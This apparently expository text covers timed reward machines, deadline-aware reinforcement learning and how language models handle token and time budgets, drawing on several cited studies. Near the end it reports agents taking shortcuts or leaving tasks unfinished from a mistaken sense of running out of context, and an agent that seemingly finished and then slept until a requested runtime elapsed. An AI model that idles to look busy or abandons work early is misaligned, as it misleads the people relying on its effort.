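Some tasks have several timing demands, such as a minimum wait followed by a deadline. The timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues can express these. Such a machine runs alongside the environment, pays the rewards and has four main parts:

- **States** record progress, such as whether the passenger is in the taxi.
- **Clocks** measure the time since their last reset.
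- **Guards** are conditions on the clocks that a transition between states must satisfy, such as $y \leq 14$.
- **Resets** set chosen clocks back to zero during a transition.

Rewards can depend on a transition or on the time spent in a state. The agent chooses both an action and how long to wait before taking it. Each action takes one time unit, so waiting for $d$ units and then acting advances every clock by $d + 1$.

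In the taxi example, the agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and takes her to her destination. Traffic is heavy, so the machine gives a higher reward for a move when clock $x$ is above 1. The agent must also pick up the passenger while clock $y$ is at most 14. The machine has to reset $x$ after every move so that it times each move separately, while $y$ keeps running.

With whole-number clocks, a slow move takes at least two units, one to wait and one to drive. If the passenger is six moves away, the taxi can drive slowly all the way and pick her up at time 13. If she is eight moves away, eight slow moves and the pickup would take 17 units, so the taxi can make only five slow moves and has to make the other three quickly. It picks her up at exactly time 14. After the pickup this deadline no longer applies, and the taxi can drive slowly to the destination.

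The policy takes as input the clock values, the taxi's situation and the state of the machine. It needs the clock values because a taxi three moves from the passenger should drive slowly when $y$ is 5, but has to make every move quickly when $y$ is 10 to arrive in time. If the designer used the same machine to give rewards but hid the clocks from the agent, the agent couldn't tell these two situations apart, and the problem of hidden time would return.

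### Whole numbers, fine steps and corners

Roy and colleagues compare three ways of representing clock values. One, the digital clock, uses whole numbers up to the largest constant in the guards, plus one extra value for anything later. Another, uniform discretisation, divides each time unit into equal parts. Two clocks that run to 14 have 256 combinations of values in whole units and 5,184 in steps of 0.2.

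The corner-point method groups clock values that satisfy the same guards and will cross the next whole numbers in the same order. In each group, it considers only values very close to the whole-number corners, such as just over 1. The best delays tend to be there, because an agent that has to pass a threshold usually gains by waiting no longer than necessary.

A digital clock, which counts only whole units of time, can rule out every good plan. In one example, an agent must wait before its first move, but for less than one unit. Waiting for 0.1 units gives a return of about 11.1. A digital clock allows a wait of 0 or 1, and these give about −3.7 and −4.1. The return approaches 11.3 as the wait shrinks toward zero, but a wait of exactly zero breaks the rule, so no best policy exists.

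The same loophole affects the taxi. In continuous time, a wait of 0.01 units before each move satisfies $x > 1$, so the agent could collect the reward for driving slowly while hardly slowing down. A designer who wants two units per move has to write $x \geq 2$.

Roy and colleagues tested the methods on the taxi grid and on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in which a move works as intended 80% of the time. They trained agents with Q-learning for up to 300,000 steps and averaged ten runs. The corner-point method often earned more reward than the digital clock when tasks required long delays, most clearly in a Frozen Lake task with precise timing. The researchers also tested ordinary reward machines, but those agents were at a disadvantage because they could not choose to wait.

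Agents also earned higher returns and had shorter episodes, with both digital and corner-point clocks, when the program generated extra experience. Because the designer has written the machine, the program can start from a real move and calculate what the reward would have been with other clock readings or delays.

Adding clocks multiplied the number of possible states, but the agents visited only a small fraction of them:

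| Task | Digital clock: possible states | Digital clock: visited | Corner points: possible states | Corner points: visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second machine | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first machine | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

The taxi itself has only 500 states. Most combinations in the larger totals cannot be reached from the starting state, and learning took at most about six minutes.

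An exact specification doesn't remove the need for frequent rewards. In another taxi task, the agent had to wait at least 12 time units before the pickup, reach a green zone within the next 15 and drop off the passenger within 15 more. It did not learn to do this reliably when it received 1 point for completing all three stages and 0 otherwise, but it did when it received extra rewards for each stage. Roy and colleagues say these rewards leave the specification unchanged. That is true of the timing rules, but the extra rewards are again proxies, and in a random environment they could favour a policy that often completes the first two stages over one that more often completes all three.

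### Learning for every deadline at once

If a policy has learned with only one deadline, it may need more training when the deadline changes. One way around this is to learn the chance of success for many deadlines together. *C-Learning* (2020) defines $C(s, a, g, h)$ as the probability of reaching goal $g$ from state $s$ in at most $h$ steps, if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy. The best achievable value satisfies

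$$C^*(s, a, g, h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} C^*(s', a', g, h-1)\right]$$

when the agent is not yet at the goal and $h$ is at least 1. The value is 1 at the goal and 0 if time runs out elsewhere.

With $h = 30$, the robot's estimated chance of success is 0.9 on the risky 10-step route and 0 on the safe 40-step route. With $h = 50$, the estimates are 0.9 and 1, so the robot switches to the safe route without new training. More time never lowers the best possible chance of success, but a learned policy can still do worse with more time, for example by avoiding the goal when $h$ is large. An estimate that falls as $h$ grows is therefore a useful warning sign.

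A reward timeline applies a similar idea to the size and timing of rewards. An ordinary value estimate combines all future rewards into one number. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step from now is worth 0.81 and a reward of 2 at the tenth is worth 0.77, so the two prospects look nearly the same. A timeline instead keeps an estimate $w_k$ of the reward expected at each delay $k$. With $H$ steps left, the agent compares actions by

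$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k.$$

If the agent has five steps left, the two prospects are worth 1 and 0. If it has twelve, they are worth 1 and 2, so it now prefers the second without relearning.

*Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) presents a method for estimating a timeline of future events on a logarithmic scale, with finer detail for the near future than for the distant future. This saves slots, as scale-invariant memory does for past events, but when a deadline falls inside a slot, the agent can't tell whether a reward in that slot will arrive in time. If one slot covers steps 17 to 32 and the deadline is 20 steps away, a reward at step 18 looks the same as one at step 24. The distinction becomes clearer as the deadline approaches, but by then the agent may have chosen the wrong route.

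Learning values for several discount factors also preserves some information about timing. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, combined such values to approximate hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of $t$ the weight $1/(1+kt)$. They also found that learning several horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong value-based agent, even without hyperbolic discounting. A few exponential curves combine easily into a smooth curve like this one, but approximating a sharp deadline is much harder because it takes large positive and negative weights, which magnify small errors in the estimated values.

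A timeline also describes what will happen if the agent keeps its current policy after the next action, but a new deadline may require a different policy. In the Queue of Cars, suppose a car is one slot from the exit with two steps left, and its timelines come from an agent that always queues. The chance of success in these timelines is 0.75 for queueing now and 0.85 for overtaking now, so the car overtakes. But the best plan is to queue first and overtake only if necessary. The recursion in *C-Learning* would find this plan because it chooses the best later action for each amount of time left.

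### The price of relying on a stated deadline

An agent that sees a clock may learn to follow it and ignore its surroundings. If every episode starts the same way and nothing is random, the step number alone determines the right action. The agent can then learn a timetable, such as "turn left at step 5", and earn a perfect score. A blocked road or a different starting point would make the timetable useless. Varying the starting states and deadlines during training encourages the agent to use its other observations too.

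A reward that depends only on meeting the deadline also gives the agent no reason to finish early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) notes this in statistics, where a program bets repeatedly against a hypothesis and rejects it once its winnings are large enough. When the program's only aim was to reject the hypothesis before a fixed deadline, it could reject early, but it bet conservatively until the deadline was close.

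Using all the available time is sensible unless the deadline is wrong. In the two-state example, the agent that stays once and then moves arrives at step 2, so it fails if the true deadline is step 1, while the as-soon-as-possible agent succeeds. Liu and colleagues point out that training a deadline-safe policy requires a deadline in advance, while training a fast one doesn't. When the deadline is unknown and outcomes are certain, rewarding speed is safer.

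A designer can also add a very small penalty per step to the deadline reward. Suppose the agent receives 10 for success and −10 for failure, and each step subtracts 0.001. The penalties total at most 0.1 over a 100-step episode, while each percentage point of on-time probability adds 0.2 to the expected reward. The agent will then finish early when the risk is small, and will never give up more than half a percentage point of its chance of being on time.

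## Language models under token and clock limits

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a reinforcement learning agent, it picks one token per step and observes all the text so far, starting with the user's instructions (the prompt). Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them with rewards for correct answers. The working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so these models face both time limits and deadlines, usually without a clock.

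### Tokens, tool calls and seconds

Time for a language model can mean the tokens it has written, the tool calls it has made (such as running a program or searching the web), or the seconds that have passed.

Tool calls are easy to track because each call and its result stay in the text. Every token stays there too, so the text, unlike the gate, looks different at every step. The model still has to estimate the text's length, because the text contains no running total.

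Seconds leave no such record. If a model writes $n$ tokens at $v$ tokens per second, and its tools and users take another $w$ seconds, the elapsed time is

$$t = \frac{n}{v} + w.$$

The model can estimate $n$, but $v$ and $w$ depend on hardware, networks and people. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which may take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) argues that a model would need to know its own speed to estimate how many seconds pass while it writes.

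Even a model that counts its tokens perfectly can't work out its remaining budget, because the limit is set in software outside the model. At token 5,000, it can't distinguish a limit of 6,000 from one of 60,000. The software can supply the limit in the prompt or through a tool. *ChronoState* (2026) describes another kind of clock input, which passes the elapsed time to the model through a hidden channel instead of the prompt.

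### A maximum length as a hidden time limit

During training, developers cap the length of an answer, which imposes a hidden time limit. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the cap, generation stops and there is no final answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so sound reasoning cut off by the cap scores the same as a wrong answer.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tests two remedies. Its starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method in which the model answers each problem several times, here 16. Each answer's reward $r_i$ then becomes an advantage,

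$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose eight answers are correct, four are wrong and four hit the cap. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so each cut-off answer has an advantage of −1. The update then discourages every token in it, including steps that would have led to the solution.

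GRPO doesn't estimate values, so it can't bootstrap past the cut-off as Pardo and colleagues' agents did. The simplest alternative is to leave cut-off answers out of the update, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering. Filtering raised the score from 30% to 36% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

Filtering treats the cap as a convenience of training, and it gives the model no reason to stop. *DAPO* reports that very long answers often contain gibberish and repetition, and filtering alone would never penalise one that ran into the cap. The other remedy is a graded penalty, which the system adds to the reward for correctness. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens it is

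$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

With a cap $L_{\max}$ of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ of 4,096, the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens, reaching 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 1 at the cap. A correct answer that just fits under the cap therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer of that length scores −1 − 1 = −2. A short wrong answer scores −1, so a model with less than a 50% chance of success does better to guess early than to use all the available tokens.

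Adding the graded penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. Filtering and the penalty together account for 9 of the 20 points between plain GRPO (30%) and the full system (50%), but the techniques were added one at a time, so each one's share depends on the order. The penalty's three-point gain is also only about one problem out of 30. Each score averages 32 attempts at the same problems, which reduces the noise in testing but doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

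Plain GRPO also has an unintended incentive toward longer wrong answers. It averages the update within each answer first, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in one of 1,000. *DAPO* found that answers grew excessively long under this scheme. Weighting all tokens equally limited their length and raised the score by one more point.

The cap was the same for every problem and was never shown to the model. Like training with a gate that always shuts after step 10, training under such a cap can teach a habitual length, but not how to adapt to a different cap.

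### A token budget in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the limit in the prompt. They added an instruction to each training problem to think for a certain number of tokens, which they drew at random between 100 and 4,000. If the prompt requests $n^*$ tokens and the model writes $n$, the reward for the exact version is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

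Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. If the prompt specifies 3,600 tokens and the model solves the problem in 600, it receives only 0.1 if it stops there. To get a higher reward it has to keep writing, much as an agent that must act at a set moment has to wait.

A second version treats the number as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

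where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ has the same value as before, a correct answer earns 0.5 when it uses the whole budget, 0.8 when it finishes 1,000 tokens early and 0.2 when it finishes 1,000 tokens late.

The reward can therefore favour a faster answer over a more accurate one, even when both meet the limit. Suppose a model with a budget of 2,000 tokens has a 60% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and a 90% chance after 2,000. A correct answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens and 0.5 at 2,000, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the short attempt and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the long one.

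Training with length instructions reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments. Aggarwal and Welleck compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with the same model trained without length instructions. The exact version was about 1% less accurate, mostly on the hardest competition problems. The maximum version matched the comparison model's accuracy and often used up to half as many tokens as the exact version. However, the comparison model had trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, so the 1% doesn't include any accuracy lost to that cap.

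Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the output length, so smaller budgets reduced it, but cutting the model off reduced it far more. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, a method that forces a model without this training to stop at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to keep it going.

On mathematics problems, the average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length. This average covers a whole test set, so long and short answers cancel out, and individual answers can miss by more. On other kinds of questions, the error was 20% to 40%. The model received the requested length only once, at the start, so it must have used its own text to judge how far it had got. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to track roughly how many tokens it has written.

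The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the method to train a reasoning model with larger budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The model trained on the exact reward for about 300 steps and then on the maximum reward for about 100.

### Hurrying before the context runs out

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, and a long coding job can fill it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Anthropic's model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was nearly out of room, even if plenty remained. Cognition calls this behavior "context anxiety". The model's estimates of the tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low.

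Wrapping up is sensible if the context window is almost full. A model that wraps up too early has misjudged how much room is left, like the agent at the gate that leaves at step 9 because its counter runs fast.

Cognition found that instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to prevent this, and it had to repeat them at the end. It also switched on a window of a million tokens but never used more than 200,000. The model then worked normally.

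This is a developer's account of its own product, and it does not report how often the model stopped early, with or without the larger window. The workaround comes closest to an experiment, because it raised the apparent limit without changing the usable space. If the effect is real, the model was responding to its estimate of the space left rather than to the length of its text. A controlled test would start many runs from identical transcripts, vary only the stated number of remaining tokens, and count the unfinished tasks.

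### Estimating seconds

Controlled studies have tested whether models can estimate time in seconds. In one, Garikaparthi asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them and then timed the tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real time, and the older GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The other two, both small open models, underestimated on average, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the real times.

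The models were no better at estimating afterwards how long a task had taken. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds. In a test with tools, it gave "30 seconds" as the duration of jobs that had run for ten minutes.

Garikaparthi also asked four models which of two tasks would take longer, using 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was faster. GPT-5 got only two right, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that it judges time by apparent difficulty. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The other three models scored close to chance, and if all four guessed at random, at least one would do this badly about one time in eight.

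Telling a language model how much time is left can change what it does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 97 of 300 when each message also included the number of seconds left.

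The agents could agree quickly. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, they closed at least 98% of deals, and the timed negotiations lasted about seven turns on average. Both agents also knew that each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute, so they could have estimated the elapsed time fairly well by counting words. The average negotiation without a countdown contained 627 words, or about 250 seconds of speech.

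Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the countdown worked only by reminding the agents that a deadline existed. They repeated the total time at every turn instead, which did not consistently have the same effect. Telling the agents to keep track of time themselves helped some models and hurt others. Even with the countdown, two thirds of the negotiations failed, so not knowing how much time is left is only part of the problem.

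*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) similarly found that models can be given the time without using it. It compared models' and people's choices about whether an agent should call a tool again or rely on an earlier result that may be out of date. Stating the elapsed time in each message, such as "two minutes have passed", brought most models no closer to the human choices than timestamps did. A few improved, by at most 4%.

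### Answering within T seconds

In *Interoception*, a 2026 course project at Stanford University, Harsh Singh tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the time it is given. For each problem, the model must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target number within a time budget $T$ of 1 to 40 seconds. It reasons in chunks of 128 tokens. After each chunk, a simulated clock advances by about 4.5 seconds, and the prompt shows the time elapsed and the time left.

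Singh measures pacing by the correlation between the budget $T$ and the time $t$ at which the model answers. A correlation near 1 means the model takes longer when the budget is larger, and 0 means it ignores the budget. In the table, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $f = \min(1, T/t)$ is 1 for an answer on time and falls as the answer gets later.

| Training reward | Correct | Gave an answer | Correlation with the budget |
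|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 15% | 100% | 0.79 |
| $c$ | 55% | 58% | −0.01 |
| $c \cdot f$ | 41% | 78% | 0.16 |
| $c + 0.10f$ | 39% | 52% | −0.09 |
| $c + 0.15f$ | 50% | 58% | −0.06 |
| $c + 0.30f$ | 17% | 100% | 0.90 |

The untrained model already paced itself when it was given the remaining time, perhaps partly because the prompt also included an instruction to answer when time was nearly up. Training for correct answers removed the pacing, and the model then took 4.3 times the budget on average to answer. A larger bonus for punctuality restored the pacing, but accuracy fell back to 17%. Singh also tried a bonus that peaked at exactly $T$ seconds and a second round of training that penalised the model for drifting from a well-paced version of itself. Neither produced a model that was both accurate and well paced.

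The experiments don't establish Singh's conclusion that the trade-off is robust. Accuracy here includes late answers, so the model reached 55% partly by exceeding its time budget. Every reward in the study also gives some credit for a late correct answer. With a budget of 10 seconds, a correct answer after 40 seconds still gets a reward of 0.25 under $c \cdot f$. If the model has a 15% chance of being right on time and a 70% chance after 40 seconds, its expected reward is higher for answering late (0.175) than on time (0.15). The study omits the obvious comparison, a reward of 1 for a correct answer by the deadline and 0 otherwise.

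The experiments also used only one task, one small model, and one training run per setting. Singh notes that one odd result in the series probably came from the random seed rather than the setting under study.

*Timely Machine*, which appeared in January 2026, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to work within time budgets, using a tool that reports the time left. Singh's project came later, though Singh knew of no earlier study of reinforcement learning for wall-clock pacing. When the time budget was cut to three quarters of normal, the *Timely Machine* model finished more tasks on time than the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which failed to adapt. On easier mathematics problems, most of the answers it finished on time were also correct, so meeting a time limit doesn't always make a model less accurate.

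### Working for a set time

Agents on longer jobs can usually look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well agents use this ability on 222 tasks, including programming, research and office work. They ran every task with three different periods, each between one minute and 60 hours, and told the agent to work for the full period. The software never forced an agent to stop when the period ended.

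| Agent | Ended within 5% of the request | Typical error factor | Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The two OpenAI models ran in different software from Fable, but most of the difference in results remained when the researchers swapped Fable's and Astra's software.

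A clock helps only if the agent checks it. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time, and answered after 15 minutes.

An agent can also run for the requested time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 158 of Astra's runs and classified them. In 14 runs, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. In 74, it rechecked earlier work, which can be useful. The longest time request, typically 16 times the shortest, raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

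In another experiment, the researchers let agents finish a task without a time request and then asked how long it had taken. With the full transcript, Sol's typical error was 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable and Astra by about 2.6. The agents had been relying on those cues. Much of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable, so agents can still roughly estimate duration from the rest of the transcript, such as the number of actions.

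### When thinking uses up the time

Unlike the tasks described so far, a game that keeps running changes while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test environments for this problem.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how much thinking time lowers a model's scores by running the same games with and without pausing for its response. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they were paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

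Even Jev can be too slow. In one game of Snake, it chose a safe left turn but took 824 milliseconds to respond, while the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved down a row, where turning left was fatal. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a related result from Gaia2, a test with a simulated clock, where agents did worse on time-sensitive tasks when they put more effort into reasoning.

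Pan and colleagues improved Jev by doing the slow thinking between games. GPT-6.1-sol analyzed Jev's failures and wrote short instructions for the next attempt. After two rounds, Jev's average score on new tasks rose to 24.19, with no change to its speed.

An agent can also learn when thinking is worth the time. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied this in Speed Hex and Speed Go, board games in which each player has a limited clock. The player is a search program, not a language model. It simulates possible continuations before each move, and every simulation uses one tick of its clock. When the clock runs out, the program has to play its remaining moves without searching.

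A small network, the gate, decides how long to search before each move. In Speed Hex it can choose 2, 8, 32 or 128 simulations. A player with 300 ticks that always chose 128 simulations could make only two moves, while one with 4,100 ticks could make 32 moves. The gate receives the board, the search program's assessment of the position and the remaining time. Muppidi and colleagues trained it with PPO on games with many different clocks.

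Averaged over five clock sizes, the gate's expected score was 0.58 in Speed Hex, against 0.46 for the best fixed rule. In Speed Go it was 0.59 against 0.51. With 300 ticks the gate mostly chose the shortest search, and with 4,100 it searched deeply much more often. An agent should adapt this way when the deadline changes from game to game, but the gate works under easier conditions than a language model. It is given the exact time left, and each search takes a known number of ticks, whereas a language model starts to reason without information about how many seconds it will take.
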